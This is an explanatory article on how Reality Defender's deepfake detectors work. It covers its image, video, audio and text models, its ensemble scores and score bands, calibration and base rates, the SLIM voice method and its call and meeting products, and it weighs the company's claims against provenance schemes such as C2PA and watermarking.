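# How Reality Defender detects deepfakes: its models, probability scores and test results

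## Why does Reality Defender judge the media itself rather than its record of origin?

Reality Defender is a New York company that sells software for detecting deepfakes, which are audio, video and images generated or altered with AI to pass as genuine. Ben Colman, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2021. *Reality Defender*, a profile published by Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed the company, lists a team of 54 and includes the company's statement that large banks, media organisations and governments use its detection. Biometric Update reported that its Series A, an early round of venture funding, raised $33 million from investors including Accenture, IBM Ventures and Booz Allen Ventures. In September 2026 the audit and advisory firm KPMG LLP took a minority stake on undisclosed terms. Umesh (2026), in *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender*,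 wrote that KPMG will use the technology in its cyber-security and fraud-prevention work.

The software takes a file or a live call and scores how likely the content is to be synthetic. It mainly examines the sound or picture itself, an approach the company calls inference. The alternative is provenance, which starts from a record of where the file came from. Large technology companies have backed provenance, as have lawmakers in Europe and California.

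### What a detector decides

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review of the field by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), defines a deepfake as media that AI played a material part in making and that is realistic enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. The definition covers face swaps, voice clones (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person), lip movements altered to fit new audio, and whole scenes generated from a text prompt. It excludes cropping and colour correction.

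According to Gazis and colleagues, a detector tests whether the statistical patterns in a signal fit natural capture or synthetic generation better. It cannot test whether the media gives a false impression. A genuine clip with a false caption should therefore pass, but a harmless portrait that its owner retouched with AI may not.

Most detectors give their finding as a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold for calling something fake. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a bank treats every caller who scores 70 or more as fake. If a real customer on a bad line scores 74, the bank has a false positive, which is genuine media labeled as fake. If a thief's voice clone scores 61, the bank has a false negative, and the thief may empty an account. Lowering the threshold to 60 would catch this thief, but the bank would also challenge more real customers. Moving the threshold reduces one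 kind of error and increases the other, so reducing both requires a detector that better separates real callers from fake ones.

### Signed records and watermarks

The main provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a partnership whose members include Google, Adobe and the BBC. Its records, shown to users as Content Credentials, rely on digital signatures. When a camera, image generator or editing program that supports the standard saves a file, it writes a short statement of the tool used, the time and the changes made. It also computes a hash of the content, a string of characters that a fixed formula derives from the data and that changes if even one pixel does. It then signs the statement and hash together with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that names the key's owner.

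Anyone who receives the file can check it with software that recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The software also uses the public key that matches the secret key to confirm who signed, and checks whether a trusted authority issued the certificate. If someone has retouched the picture since it was signed, the two hashes differ and the check fails. An editing program that follows the standard avoids this failure by adding a signed entry for each round of changes, so an honestly edited file builds up a history.

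A watermark is part of the content itself, whereas a signed record only travels with the file. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 36 image detectors, describes Google's SynthID as an imperceptible signal added to a generator's output as it is created. For an image, the provider's software shifts pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching decoder can later test for in a suspect file. The result is statistical because cropping and compression degrade the pattern. A picture with no SynthID mark could still have come from a generator that never used SynthID.

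### Traces in the media

Inference doesn't require any cooperation from whoever made the file. Developers collect genuine and synthetic recordings, label them, and train a model until its outputs separate the two groups. The trained model then assigns a number to a new file. Developers don't have to specify which traces the model should use, which is convenient but risky, because the model may rely on irrelevant ones. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors owed their apparently high accuracy to JPEG compression artifacts in the training images rather than to traces left by a generator.

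The real traces come from how generators work. Many generators enlarge a small grid of values into a full picture, which leaves regular patterns in the image's frequency spectrum that are measurable but invisible to a viewer. Generative adversarial networks, an older family in which one network makes images and a second classifies them as real or fake, also leave statistical fingerprints. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, leave different ones. Face swaps are harder to detect in one respect, because most of the frame is genuine. The evidence is where the new face meets the original picture, in warped geometry or imperfect blending. In video, lighting or lip movement may be inconsistent between frames even though each frame looks fine alone.

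Reality Defender says it looks for similar signs: visual artifacts, unnatural voice patterns, odd body movements and distorted facial expressions. It runs several models on each file because a model trained on one kind of sign may miss another.

### The case for inference, and a claim that does not hold

Reality Defender gives its reasons in *Deepfake Detection*, an undated essay that refers to the EU's AI Act as recent. Provenance works only if the makers of generators take part, and the company thought a reliable common standard "practically impossible" with so many firms going in different directions. Deshmukh and colleagues, academics who tested Reality Defender alongside its competitors, also worry about participation. They write that marking schemes give no protection against the mass of unmarked content already in circulation or against generators whose makers decline to join.

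The law has changed since the essay. The EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated and AI-altered content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A grace period for generators already on the market ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August, requires makers of publicly accessible generators to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. An amendment of 30 September extended this requirement to services with fewer than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

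Marking is no longer optional for firms that obey these laws, so this part of Reality Defender's argument is weaker than it was. It still mostly holds for the customers the company cares about most, because it pitches its product mainly as a defense against fraud. The laws don't make provenance any more useful for catching a fraudster who downloads an open model and deletes the marking code.

Reality Defender also argues that records of origin get lost. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original's signed metadata. The objection is weaker for watermarks, because a screenshot copies the watermark along with the picture, though resizing and recompression may damage it.

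The company also argues that people can strip or fake marks, and that some firms sell this as a service. It attributes the point to unnamed "experts" and offers no measurements. Regulators have nevertheless acted as if marks can be stripped. The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content expects at least two layers of marking for most content, in case one fails, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). California has gone further and prohibited the deletion of digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

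The essay confuses different kinds of mark when it warns about forgery. It treats C2PA as a watermarking project and describes a watermark as a stamp in the metadata. Anyone can pass off a genuine photograph as a deepfake by writing an image generator's name into an unsigned metadata field, but forging a C2PA signature in someone else's name requires that party's secret key, or a flaw in the device or program that holds it. The company's warning is fair for plain tags and may be fair for some watermarks. It is much less fair for signed records, which engineers designed to resist forgery.

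The essay's weakest claim is that provenance needs "ground truth", by which the company means a verifiably unaltered version of the media to compare with the suspect copy. Neither C2PA nor watermarking requires the original. A C2PA check compares the file with a hash in the file's own record, and a watermark decoder searches the file for a pattern. Reality Defender also says that ground truth requires a range of authentic samples, with careful labels showing which portions of the media have been manipulated. That reasonably describes the data needed to train a detector, so this requirement applies mostly to inference. An investigator who has the original can learn a lot by comparing it with the suspect copy, but that is a separate method from checking credentials.

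### The case for provenance

California's legislators argued for records of origin in the findings that open their September amendment (CalMatters, 2026). They wrote that letting consumers verify where content came from is "paramount to combating misinformation", but conceded that the technology is still developing. The hidden disclosure they require must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

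Signed records offer an exact check, which detectors cannot. The check passes only if the hashes match and the signature is valid. The result does not depend on how convincing the picture is, and better image generators will not make the signatures easier to forge. Gazis and colleagues describe provenance as a question of where something came from and detection as a question of whether it looks fake.

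Judging whether something looks fake gets harder over time. Gazis and colleagues call detection an arms race, in which generators improve, the telltale artifacts shift, and every round of compression on a social platform alters the signal further. Deshmukh and colleagues cite GenImage, a large benchmark on which detectors trained on one set of generators lost substantial accuracy on generators they had not seen. A company that relies on inference therefore has to keep collecting new fakes and retraining its models. Reality Defender says it updates its models constantly, but it overstates what detection can do when it promises, in its essay, a scan for "traces of manipulation that cannot be hidden". Deepfake makers often finish by smoothing and re-encoding their work, which hides the obvious traces, and Deshmukh and colleagues cite studies in which small deliberate changes to an image defeated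 detectors that otherwise performed well.

Signatures are exact, but they have limits too. A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone could point a signing camera at a screen. A missing signature means very little while most genuine photographs carry none. Provenance therefore can't help a bank decide whether an unsigned selfie from a new customer is real, and Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that detectors remain the only option for unmarked content. This seems to be the best argument for the company's approach, and it doesn't depend on the claim about ground truth.

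### RealScan's metadata check

In the essay, the company suggests using provenance alongside inference. A platform could first read metadata and watermarks to quickly identify common AI-generated material that nobody has tried to disguise, then use inference to confirm or contradict the result.

RealScan, Reality Defender's product for scanning files, can now check an image's metadata as well as run detection models on it. According to Brinsmead's *Understanding Your Image Scan Results*, a post on the company's site, an administrator can switch this check on. A second option, Context Aware analysis, looks at the image's wider context. The metadata check searches the file for tags that tools such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E leave behind, for C2PA records of origin and editing, and for encoding patterns that do not fit a camera. Anything it finds counts towards the Final Conclusion,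 RealScan's verdict of Authentic, Suspicious or Manipulated. If it finds nothing, the verdict rests on the other methods. This is the right way to treat missing metadata, because metadata is easily lost.

When metadata is the main signal, RealScan shows no overall score. Brinsmead doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that a tag is either in the file or not, so a percentage would suggest a calculation that never took place. Brinsmead calls metadata a "deterministic" signal on the same grounds, although a tag can be present and still be false. The company claimed in its essay that faked metadata could not sidestep its method, and that is still true of the detection models. With the metadata check on, however, someone might push the verdict towards Manipulated by writing a generator's name into a genuine photograph, and Brinsmead describes no safeguard against this. Brinsmead also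 doesn't mention whether RealScan verifies the signature that makes a C2PA record hard to forge or only reads the record's contents.

Brinsmead presents the check as a way to find signs of AI generation, and gives no example in which a valid camera signature clears an image that the models suspect. The list of what it reads does not include watermarks such as SynthID. "Inference-based" is therefore still a fair name for the core of the system, though not for all of it. Unless an administrator turns on the extra methods, the verdict on an image comes from the detection models alone.

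## How do several models produce one score, and what does the score mean?

Reality Defender began as a small non-profit with a single detection model. In *A Kitchen Sink Approach to Deepfake Detection*, a post on the company's site, Steinhardt writes that one model made sense while deepfakes were a marvel that took clusters of computers to generate, but that in the real world "it did absolutely nothing". The post gives no test results, but the claim is plausible because detectors tend to lose accuracy on generators they have not seen.

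Attackers can also exploit the gap. Colman points out in *Why Multiple Detection Models Matter* that a fraudster who runs into a detector for one kind of generator can switch to another. Running several models leaves fewer generators to switch to, though a fraudster may still find one that none of them covers. Steinhardt writes of examining each file from "thousands of different approaches", but the company's help pages list only eight models for images, three for video and one for text.

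### Image models

Huang writes in the help page *Image Detection* that four of the image models examine only the face and four examine the whole frame. Each face model has a full-frame counterpart that targets the same kind of fake.

The GAN models target pictures made by generative adversarial networks. Ben M's *Understanding your Results* lists the signs as geometric distortions, mismatches between resolution and frequency, and the fingerprints of StyleGAN, a well-known face generator. The Diffusion models target pictures from generators such as Midjourney, which may have overly smooth textures or unusually uniform noise. The FaceSwap models look for the boundary of a face pasted over another, and for features that don't belong to the same person.

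Huang calls the remaining kind of model Universal and describes it as a general-purpose detector of signs that many techniques share. Brinsmead's post on scan results instead lists a model for visual noise analysis. *Reality Defender Deepfake Detection*, the documentation from PeakMetrics, a partner that has built the detector into its dashboard, does the same. Both sources list four kinds of model, and the other three match Huang's, so Universal and visual noise analysis are probably two names for one model.

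Examining the face and the full frame separately helps locate the manipulation. If someone swaps a face in a genuine photograph, the face models should give high outputs, but the full-frame models may not. If a generator made the whole picture, both groups may give high outputs.

Huang says the full-frame models are also more effective when faces are small or partly hidden. How the platform handles a picture with no face is less clear. Reality Defender's developer documentation page *Media Detail* lists "no faces detected/faces too small" as a reason for returning no verdict. Regan says in *How to Evaluate Deepfake Detection for Enterprise Use* that media without a person as its main subject is outside the platform's scope. A generated picture of a flooded street may therefore get no score, or get one even though the platform isn't meant to assess such pictures.

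Many of the image models are vision transformers, neural networks that divide a picture into small patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. This lets them use evidence from distant parts of a picture, such as light falling from two directions. Essig writes in *Image Detection* that the company trained its models on real and fake images, including millions from GANs and diffusion models.

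### Video models

The three video models are Dynamics, Universal and Guided. Huang's *Video Detection* describes Dynamics as a motion model that analyses inconsistencies over the length of the video. Universal examines faces and movement across frames for signs of manipulation, and Ben M says it covers many generation methods. Guided focuses on facial features that differ between real and generated faces, such as the area around the eyes and very brief expressions.

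Another help page, Essig's *Video Detection*, describes only two video models and is probably older. The company trained one on known real and fake videos. It trained the other on real videos that it had distorted with random rotations, resizing and geometric noise to imitate the flaws that face manipulation leaves. The second model's training doesn't depend on existing deepfakes, so it may cope better with a new face-swapping tool. It may do worse on fully generated videos, which don't necessarily contain these distortions. Guided may be the second model's successor, because Hsieh, in *Visual Deepfake Detection Upgrades on Reality Defender*, announced a video model based on facial representations learned from real samples, and Huang describes Guided in similar terms.

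Essig says the video models ignore the soundtrack, which the audio models score separately. Genuine footage with a cloned voice laid over it could therefore get a low video score, and a customer who looked only at that score would miss the fake. Ben M lists "lip-sync irregularities" among the signs that Dynamics detects. If Essig's description still holds, the phrase must refer to odd mouth movements, since the model has no sound to compare them with.

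### The text model

Reality Defender added text detection in September 2023. In its press release, Reality Defender (2023) said the tool worked on English text from any large language model, needed as few as 200 characters and had "over 99.82% efficiency". Efficiency could mean overall accuracy or the share of AI-written texts that the tool caught, because it is not a standard measure for detectors. The release doesn't include a false positive rate or describe the test.

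The company has since become more cautious. In its web application guide (Reality Defender, 2024), it asks for at least 200 words, roughly five or six times as much text as 200 characters. It lists short inputs, heavy jargon and mixtures of human and AI writing as known limitations in *Learn about RD's Deepfake Detection Methods*.

A single model produces the text score, so no scores need to be combined. Hsieh explains in *How does Reality Defender detect generative text?* that the model learned from many pairs of human- and machine-written texts. It reads the whole input and converts it into a long list of numbers that captures statistical patterns. Ben M gives predictable structure and little variety in word choice as examples of such patterns. Ren says in *Why do you believe the Reality Defender text model is superior* that the company evaluates the model on an internal collection of texts,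 but gives no results.

Nobody seems to have published an outside test of the text model. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 study, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and the open-source RoBERTa. Pangram almost never mislabelled human text as AI-generated or AI-generated text as human, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. Detection from 200 characters is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that Reality Defender's model can do it.

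Reality Defender may also be losing interest in text detection. Its developer documentation still lists the text model, but its current product page, *Screen incoming media for AI manipulation*, offers only audio, video and image analysis.

### Combining the outputs

For images and video, the software must combine several models' outputs into one score. Steinhardt describes a simple rule: if one model finds nothing and another finds something, the file is likely manipulated. This rule catches many fakes, but the models' false positives add up. If eight models each wrongly flagged 2% of genuine photographs, and their mistakes were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 15% of them.

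The company now describes a weighted ensemble, in which some models count more than others. Brinsmead says the weights reflect how reliable each model tends to be on a given type of content. According to Ben M, the FaceSwap model counts more when the suspected fake is an altered portrait, and the Diffusion and noise models count more when the whole image may be synthetic. For video, Dynamics counts more than Guided or Universal.

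Huang says that a video's ensemble score can be elevated even though every model's own score is low. A weighted average could not do this, because an average is never higher than its highest input. The company must therefore combine the outputs in some other way. It has not published its formula or weights, but an invented rule for three models shows how the effect can arise:

score = sigmoid(−4 + 4a + 4b + 4c)

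Here a, b and c are the models' outputs, each between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any number x into a value between 0 and 1. The −4 keeps the score low until the outputs are large enough to outweigh it.

If all three outputs are 0.05, the sum in the brackets is −3.4 and the score is 0.03. If all three are 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and the score is 0.69, even though no model rated the video more likely fake than genuine. Under this rule, one strong output among weak ones has less effect than three moderate ones. Outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.50.

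The result for three outputs of 0.4 is reasonable if each model usually gives genuine videos about 0.05. One output of 0.4 might be an accident, but three together would be unusual for a genuine video. This reasoning depends on the models making mistakes for different reasons. If heavy compression raises all three outputs, the rule counts the same flaw three times.

Developers can reduce this problem by training another model, on files known to be real or fake, to weigh the other models' outputs. This is called stacking. *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) tested both stacking and simple averaging on models of faces and sound. The individual models did well on data like their training data but worse on more varied data, while the combinations performed more consistently. This supports using ensembles in general, but Reality Defender doesn't say whether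 it uses stacking.

The company's advice on using the combined score is inconsistent. Huang recommends it as the main basis for decisions, and Reality Defender's developer documentation advises customers not to build on individual models. But Regan writes that a single score "obscures the actionable signals" and that many customers block content when any one signal is strong. Those customers are in effect back to using Steinhardt's rule, and they should expect more false positives.

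### The Context Aware check

The optional Context Aware check does not use the ensemble. For an image, it runs a reverse image search to find copies or similar pictures online. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, then uses the results to assess whether the image is real or AI-generated. This could help when a picture has few technical flaws but shows an implausible scene, or when it already appears online as a known fake.

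Brinsmead gives the rule for combining this check with the detection models. If Context Aware finds manipulation and the models do not, its finding takes precedence. If both find manipulation, the conclusion uses the models' score. If Context Aware finds nothing, the conclusion follows the models' result.

Under this rule the check can change a verdict from authentic to manipulated, but not the reverse. For example, finding a suspect photograph in a newspaper archive from 2005, long before modern image generators, would be good evidence that it is genuine. Under the rule, that evidence still could not overturn a high score from the models. Switching the check on should therefore catch more fakes but also produce more false positives. The number of additional false positives depends on the vision-language model's error rate, which the company has not published.

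Huang describes the arrangement more loosely on two help pages, as a signal that the software factors into the overall result, and mentions a similar check for video. Huang does not say on either page that the video check can override the other models.

### Score bands

Hsieh explains in *How should we interpret results?* that the score expresses how likely a file is to include any AI-generated content. A score of 80% does not mean that AI made 80% of the content. Ben M, however, says that RealScan's confidence scale applies to the amount of generated content as well as to the likelihood of manipulation.

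In November 2025 the company published the scores at which its labels change, in Finn's *How do I interpret model scores (%) for image, video and audio?*:

| Medium | Authentic | Suspicious | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0–45 | 45–55 | 55–100 |
| Video | 0–45 | 45–55 | 55–100 |
| Audio | 0–55 | 55–65 | 65–100 |

Reality Defender therefore labels an image with a score of 60 "artificial", but a voice recording with the same score only "suspicious". Finn doesn't explain the difference. The company may want fewer false alarms about real callers, or its audio models may produce higher scores for genuine recordings. A customer who applies one threshold to every medium will label some files differently from the company.

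Finn's score bands may no longer apply. The company has neither confirmed nor withdrawn them in its later pages. Brinsmead still describes Suspicious as a narrow range of scores but doesn't give its limits, and the 2026 developer documentation lists the labels without numbers. Ben M uses a different scale, from Minimal to High, also without cut-offs. Regan says customers can set their own thresholds, so two customers may treat the same score differently.

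Finn's bands run from 0 to 100, but the company never reports either extreme because, according to Finn, the models work with probabilities and cannot determine the truth about a file with complete certainty. *Media Detail* shows that a model's raw output can be exactly 0 or 1, but the software keeps the final score above 0 and below 100. This sensibly limits what the company claims, but it does not make the models less prone to overconfidence. A model that wrongly gives a file an extremely high probability of being fake will still produce a score close to 100.

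An Authentic label also does not prove that content is real. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warns that content may be synthetic even when a detection tool finds no signs of AI.

### Calibration and base rates

Reality Defender calls its combined score "calibrated" in Brinsmead's post on images and Huang's page on video. Huang's *Audio Detection* uses the same word for audio. A score is calibrated if it matches how often files turn out to be fake, so about 80% of all files scored 80 should be fake.

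To test this, a developer would score thousands of files known to be real or fake, group them by score and count the fakes in each group. If only 60% of the files scored around 80 were fake, the scores would be too high in that range.

Calibration is different from the ability to separate fakes from genuine files. If half the files in a collection are fake, a detector that gives every file a score of 50 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are fake. A detector that gives every fake 51 and every genuine file 49 separates them perfectly, but its scores are badly calibrated.

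The company does not appear to have published any calibration data, and some of its explanations fit poorly with the claim. Finn describes an audio score of 55 as "probably human". If the score were calibrated, slightly more than half of such recordings would be fake.

Even a well-calibrated score depends on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the files being checked. If a score of 90 is calibrated on a collection that is half fake, there are nine fakes for every genuine file with that score. Because the collection has as many fakes as genuine files, a fake is nine times as likely as a genuine file to score 90.

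Now suppose a bank runs the same detector on selfies from new customers, of which 1% are fake. Before the scan, the odds that a selfie is fake are 1 to 99. A score of 90 multiplies those odds by nine:

9 × 1/99 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%. Counting 10,000 selfies, of which 100 are fake and 9,900 genuine, gives the same result. If 9% of the fakes score about 90, then 1% of the genuine selfies do, so the bank would find 9 fakes and 99 real customers at that score.

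In this example, even a selfie scored 99, the top of Finn's range, would have only an even chance of being fake. The score is still useful, because a selfie scored 90 is about eight times as likely to be fake as one picked at random. A score of 90 could justify asking the customer for another form of identification, but would be a poor reason to refuse the account.

A bank could convert the scores for its own customers if it knew its own rate of fakes and the share of fakes in the collection that Reality Defender used for calibration, but the company doesn't publish that share. The bank could instead record its scores, have investigators establish which selfies were fake, and count how many of the selfies scoring around 90 were fake. It would also have to investigate some low-scoring selfies to learn how many fakes the detector had missed.

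## How does it check live voices, and how do customers use the results?

Reality Defender analyzes audio much as it analyzes images, by combining the outputs of several models. In *Enhanced Audio Detection, Now on Reality Defender*, Reality Defender (2024) described a first step that picks out the parts of a file containing a voice, so that the models don't score music or silence. The platform then scored each six-second segment separately and showed the results on a timeline, so an investigator could see, for example, that a recording was suspicious at the beginning and end but not in the middle.

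Huang now says each segment is three seconds long. An aggregation model combines the segment results into one decision on the whole file. The company hasn't explained how this model weighs the segments, which matters most when only part of a recording is fake. A ten-minute recording contains 200 segments, and a cloned sentence lasting six seconds would fill about two of them. A plain average of the results would hide the cloned sentence. Flagging the file whenever any segment looks fake would catch it, but false positives would add up across segments, as they do across models.

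### The audio models

The audio models work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a stretch of speech. According to Huang, the Advanced model uses general-purpose embeddings. The Foundational model uses embeddings from a network the company trained to expose the artifacts of many generators. The Generalizable model looks for mismatches between how a person speaks and what they say.

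Huang writes that audio analysis uses two models, then lists these three. Reality Defender's developer documentation lists only Advanced and Generalizable, under their internal names, and warns that the line-up can change. Foundational may be a recent addition or a model being retired. Each result names the models that ran, so customers can check.

### SLIM

The Generalizable model's internal name is rd-slim-aud. SLIM stands for style-linguistics mismatch, a method published by four of the company's researchers. In *SLIM* (Zhu, Koppisetti and colleagues, 2024), "style" means qualities of the voice such as identity, emotion and accent, and "linguistics" means the verbal content. The two are related in natural speech, since an upset person tends to use different words as well as a different tone. Most generators treat them as independent. A text-to-speech system applies a chosen voice to a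 text, and a voice-conversion system keeps one person's words but substitutes another person's voice.

The researchers first checked whether this leaves a measurable difference. They used 100 real recordings to find the patterns that style and linguistics share, then measured the correlation between the two in new speakers. The correlation averaged 0.31 for real speech and between 0.20 and 0.25 for six speech generators.

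They then trained SLIM in two stages. The first uses only real speech. One pretrained network, tuned to recognise emotion, supplies the style embeddings, and another, tuned to transcribe speech, supplies the linguistic ones. SLIM compresses both and learns to minimise this quantity:

loss = average over time of ‖S − L‖² + λ(‖S̄S̄ᵀ − I‖² + ‖L̄L̄ᵀ − I‖²)

S and L are the compressed style and linguistic features at a given moment, S̄ and L̄ are their averages over time, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The first part makes the style and linguistic features more similar, but the model could achieve this uselessly by outputting zeros for every recording. The second part prevents this and discourages features that duplicate one another. The model learns to match style with linguistics only on real speech, so the match should be worse on fakes.

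In the second stage, a classifier learns from labelled real and fake speech. It receives both the matched features and the original embeddings, because the mismatch values for real and fake speech overlapped too heavily to be enough on their own.

Zhu and colleagues reported equal error rates, meaning the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it wrongly flags genuine recordings. SLIM's rate was 0.6% on test data from the same collection as its labelled training examples. It rose to 12.9% on In-the-wild, a set of clips of celebrities and politicians, and to 13.5% on English speech from newer generators. On these two unfamiliar sets, the best competing models that also left their pretrained networks unchanged had rates of 24.2% and 26.5%, roughly twice SLIM's. SLIM's advantage shrank when the researchers retrained the underlying networks too, with rates of 12.5% and 10.7%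 against 17.5% and 14.5% for the best competitor.

These were good results in 2024, but an error rate of one in eight would be far too high for a bank's phone line. Zhu and colleagues also warn that SLIM may misclassify real people with atypical speech, such as those with dysarthria, a disorder that affects the muscles used in speaking. Bank customers with atypical speech could face extra security checks on every call.

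The deployed model is almost certainly based on this research. It has the same name, Huang's description matches the method, and Koppisetti signs *Reality Defender's Audio Innovation and Impact in 2024* as the company's director of applied AI for audio. But the company doesn't say what data it used to train rd-slim-aud or whether the model keeps both stages. The two hardest tests in the paper used English speech, while the platform also accepts Spanish. The paper's error rates therefore can't be used as the product's.

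Reality Defender has since worked with Purdue University on a different method, ICLAD. It prompts an audio language model to generate arguments both that a recording is real and that it is fake, and gives the model similar-sounding examples for comparison. The model does not need retraining when a new generator appears. The company's public lists of deployed models do not include one by that name.

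### What changes in a live call

A live call can provide much less speech to analyze than an uploaded recording, which may contain minutes of clear speech. A caller may say only "billing" before the phone menu chooses a queue, and the sound has already passed through a microphone, compression software and a network. Ordinary phone lines also drop high frequencies. Male (2026) says in *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy*, a post on Reality Defender's site, that those frequencies contain much of the evidence of synthesis.

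Male cites *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), in which a detector with an equal error rate below 5% in the laboratory missed 23.7% of fakes over real handsets and networks. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the drop in performance is large. Training on audio that had gone through telephone networks improved accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on a real-world benchmark, and helped more than using a larger model.

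Internet calls distort speech in their own ways. *RTCFake* (2026) describes about 600 hours of speech that researchers sent through Zoom and other platforms, keeping the originals for comparison. They built the collection because existing detectors struggle with compression and with noise suppression whose workings are unknown. Noise suppression also alters real callers' voices, so it might cause false positives as well as missed fakes.

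### RealCall

RealCall is Reality Defender's product for phone calls. The company's *How real-time voice deepfake detection works in call centers* (2024, updated in October 2026) explains that the phone system sends RealCall a copy of the audio while the call continues as normal. Huang's *RealCall Webhooks Reference* lists four possible conclusions: authentic, artificial, suspicious and inconclusive.

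Reality Defender gives different figures for how quickly it scores a call. In its call-centre guide, the company promises a score within seconds of the caller speaking. Regan writes in *The Agentic AI Caller Problem Nobody's Talking About* that detection takes under 500 milliseconds and finishes before the menu assigns the call to a queue. The sample results in Huang's *RealCall Session API* arrive after 5.4 and 7 seconds, but these are illustrations for programmers, not measurements.

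The figures are compatible if the half-second is processing time that starts once RealCall has enough speech. It probably isn't measured from the caller's first word, because the audio models work on three-second segments. A caller who says one word to the menu could therefore reach an agent before there is a verdict, though the company doesn't appear to publish how much speech RealCall needs. Male concedes that some automated callers press keys instead of speaking, which leaves nothing to analyse until after the transfer.

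By default, RealCall stops analyzing a call once it reaches a conclusion. A fraudster could exploit this by using his own voice with the automated menu and switching to a clone when the agent answers. A customer's software can guard against this by restarting the analysis later, for instance when a caller asks to add a payee.

Developers could also misread the results. One of Huang's samples labels a call authentic with a "probability" of 0.85, and another labels a call artificial with 0.95, so the number presumably expresses confidence in the label. A bank that read it as the chance of a synthetic voice would challenge the genuine caller in the first sample. RealCall can send each result to the bank's systems as soon as it is ready, but it doesn't retry failed deliveries, so a missing alert is not evidence that a caller is real.

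### RealMeeting

RealMeeting does a similar job for video meetings. In Microsoft Teams, a bot joins the meeting and scans participants one at a time, in the order they arrived. According to Essig's *User Guide*, the host sees a result for each person within a few seconds. The guide recommends at least three seconds of continuous speech and five to ten seconds with the face visible. If a participant's camera and microphone are both off, the bot searches for 30 to 60 seconds, then moves on.

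In a large meeting, the last person to join may speak for some time before the bot scans them. The bot scans everyone once, and the host must request any further scans. Essig advises one rescan of anyone labelled Manipulated, since poor lighting or a bad connection may have caused the result. This should reduce false positives, but a host who accepts a second, more favourable result will sometimes clear a deepfake.

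Ordinary camera settings complicate the analysis too. Reality Defender's *Spot deepfakes in live meetings before they influence a decision* says background blur, skin smoothing and gaze correction change the video, and tells customers to include them in their tests. It also says administrators can turn on deletion of samples after analysis, which implies the software may otherwise keep them. Essig's guide says RealMeeting stores no recordings, so a buyer with strict privacy rules should ask which is right.

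### Synthetic speech and identity

Many banks already use voice biometrics, which checks a caller's identity by comparing their voice with a recording the customer supplied earlier. RealCall tests whether a machine produced the voice, so it needs no earlier recording and works on first-time callers.

The biometric check and RealCall fail in different cases. A good clone of a customer's voice may pass the biometric check, but RealCall is meant to catch it. A thief who phones in his own voice should fail the biometric check, but RealCall should label him authentic because his voice is human. An "authentic" label therefore doesn't mean the caller is the account holder. Reality Defender likewise says that a clean RealMeeting scan neither establishes identity nor authorises a request.

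### Synthetic speech and fraud

A correct finding of synthetic speech isn't proof of fraud either. People now use AI assistants with generated voices to rebook flights or check insurance claims by phone. Male estimates that these assistants make 3–5% of incoming calls across the company's deployments and says most of the calls are legitimate. RealCall might also flag voicemail greetings, menu prompts and call-screening bots as manipulated, so it has an optional filter, off by default, that recognises them and returns "inconclusive".

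Low base rates cause the same problem here as with the bank's selfies. In Male's example, a call centre receives a million calls a month, 2% of them from AI agents. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 3% of humans would flag 19,000 AI agents and 29,400 people. If the centre hung up on every flagged caller, six in ten of those callers would be human, and most of the rest would be assistants acting for real customers. Male thinks automatic refusal is defensible only at a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which no detector reaches without tuning.

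Reality Defender says a score should prompt a check rather than decide the outcome. Its *Identify cloned voices + AI callers live* says RealCall sends a result without blocking the call, and the customer's rules determine what happens next. The call-centre guide suggests a one-time passcode, a callback to the number on file, a transfer to specialist staff or a later fraud review. If RealCall flags a genuine customer by mistake, a callback takes a minute but the customer keeps access to the account. A callback could also stop a thief with a human voice, but only if something other than the speech score triggers it.

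This is a sound way to use an imperfect detector, though the company hasn't always been so cautious. Regan's post lists ending the call as one way to handle a synthetic caller.

At a large global bank, RealCall flagged roughly one call in 2,000. The call-centre guide reports about 960 synthetic-voice calls among more than 1.7 million, with alerts going to about 600 staff. The company's RealCall page reports about 1,010 among 2.4 million, probably a later count from the same project. If the 960 include every alert, the false positive rate was at most about 0.06%, which would be excellent. But the count may exclude alerts that staff dismissed, and it doesn't include any fakes that RealCall missed. Reality Defender's *Financial Services* adds that the findings are "synthetic speech, not confirmed fraud", so the bank may have stopped hundreds of thefts or very few.

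*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes a way to measure what such figures leave out. The researchers, from the Vector Institute in Toronto, argue that even a perfect detector may fail to prevent fraud, because the alert can come too late or the recipient can ignore it. They would test whole interactions instead of clips. Each test scenario specifies the channel, the people's roles, the action the attacker wants, when the victim could complete it and when the scenario ends.

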